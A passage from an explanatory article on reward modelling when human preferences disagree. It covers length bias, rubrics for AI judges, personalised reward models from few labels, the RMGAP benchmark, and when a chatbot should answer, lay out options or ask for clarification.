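But the better answers were usually longer, which may have influenced the choices. The researchers collected 300 more comparisons after reversing which answer in each pair was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about two thirds of the choices' advantage over guessing. Without it, the 66.9% would fall to roughly 56%, hardly better than the rubrics. Some of the effect may be legitimate, since thorough legal work often takes more words.

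Rubrics may be more useful to AI judges. In *ResearchQA* (2025), two experts agreed with each other more often than the best AI judge agreed with them, and adding rubrics narrowed this difference from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points. How a judge combines the criteria also matters. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that AI raters agreed less with people when they judged each criterion separately and a response won only if it matched or beat the other on every criterion.

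Another option is to train a model to write a rubric for each question. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) did this using 5,651 pairs of research reports, each labelled by three experts. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the generated rubrics predicted 65.7% of held-out preferences. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so always choosing the majority's answer would match about 86% of the individual labels. The practical upper limit is therefore higher than the 71.4% the researchers assumed when they concluded that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

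On the $20,000 question, a rubric might give one point for explaining the cost of waiting and another for explaining the risk of a crash. Response A would earn the first point and response B the second. The developer would still have to decide which matters more, or write a rubric that rewards a response for covering both.

### Learning one person's preferences

A separate reward model for each person avoids pooling people with opposite tastes, but few people provide enough labels to train one. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) selected users and prompts that seemed suitable for personalisation, which left a median of 7 pairs per user from Chatbot Arena and 22 from PRISM. Seven choices can reveal a strong taste. Someone who prefers cautious advice 75% of the time has a 93% chance of choosing it in most of seven comparisons, but the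 chance is 61% for someone who prefers it only 55% of the time.

*EXACT* (2026) tests separate reward models for ten PRISM users, each with about 20 pairs. Average accuracy was 54.8%, 58.9% or 49.6%, depending on the starting model. These results are hard to distinguish from guessing because there were only about 200 pairs in total.

Most current methods therefore learn general patterns from many users and then adapt to each new one with a few labels. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 50 pairs from each new annotator of Reddit summaries. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses three earlier choices, but it is slower because it has to write out an evaluation before scoring a response. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a user's profile from earlier choices and gave the profile to their reward model. The model's accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with one inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred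 from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. But the five users were fictional, and GPT-4 had made their choices.

Synthetic users are easier to learn from than real ones. One test in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses 2,000 synthetic users, each with fixed preferences made by mixing the scores of ten reward models. Each pair consists of the responses a user rates highest and lowest, so the test contains few close pairs.

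Personalisation can improve a model's accuracy even if the model hasn't learned the particular person's taste, because labels from anyone in the dataset might have helped. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) checks for this by scoring a user's held-out pairs twice, once with preferences fitted to that user and once with preferences fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. The difference in accuracy is the benefit of knowing the individual.

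Reward models often miss even a preference stated in the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 sets of four responses that differed in style, such as in formality or technical detail. For each response, an AI model wrote a prompt that made that response the most suitable of the four. The most accurate reward model chose the right response from a pair 70.0% of the time. No model picked it from all four more than 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers reworded the prompt twice without changing its meaning, the model that did best on pairs kept the same ranking of all four responses 58% of the time.

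The texts in RMGAP are synthetic and concern style, so the results don't show how well reward models learn real people's tastes. But a detailed personal profile will be of limited use if a reward model doesn't account for a plain request for a short, informal answer.

### Answering, laying out the options or asking

Even a perfect estimate of how people's preferences split doesn't determine what the model should say. When people with and without savings want opposite advice, as in the earlier example, asking about savings first could satisfy 90% of them instead of half. For the 40-year-old whose circumstances fit both responses, a question would only cause delay, and it would be more useful to explain the two options. If people hardly care which response they get, a short recommendation either way is fine.

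AI judges seem to penalize chatbots for asking clarifying questions. *Diverging Preferences* reports scores out of 10 that an AI judge gave to responses to ambiguous prompts. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, though the two kinds of response may have differed in other ways. The paper also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses AI judges. In six cases, a chatbot had asked the user to clarify an underspecified prompt, and it lost five of them, but six cases are very few.

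A more general reason to expect this result is that a judge who compares single responses sees a clarifying question but not the better advice that could follow the user's reply. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests, a clarifying question nearly eliminated unwanted changes in investment advice after a mistaken answer, but a label on the first response alone would not record that benefit. A developer who wants a model to ask useful questions probably needs annotators to compare whole conversations.

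Predicting the spread of a response's scores as well as their mean can help favour responses that lay out the options. Suppose responses A and B each have a mean score of 1 and a spread of 2, while a response that explains both strategies has a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.5. The combined response ranks last by mean but first by 1st percentile, at about −0.4 against −3.7 for the others. An evasive answer that nobody likes or hates could also rank first this way, so a developer would need to check that the policy was giving useful explanations and not just avoiding commitment.

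One objection is that modelling disagreement is pointless if people have no stable preference. If annotators would choose differently tomorrow, there is no minority view to respect, and a personal reward model would fit noise. The usual reply is that an estimate of the spread in labels is useful whatever causes it. This is true for training, because a small lean in the labels shouldn't become a strong preference in the policy, whether people firmly disagree or can't decide.

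The reply is less convincing about how the model should respond, because that depends on why annotators disagree. A clarifying question helps if the user knows a fact that would settle the choice, and a personal reward model helps if the user has consistent tastes. A spread estimated from one answer per annotator can't distinguish either case from indecision, so a developer would still need to show the same annotators some pairs again and add facts about the user to others. If people contradict themselves even when they have the facts, collecting more of their choices is unlikely to reveal a personal preference.
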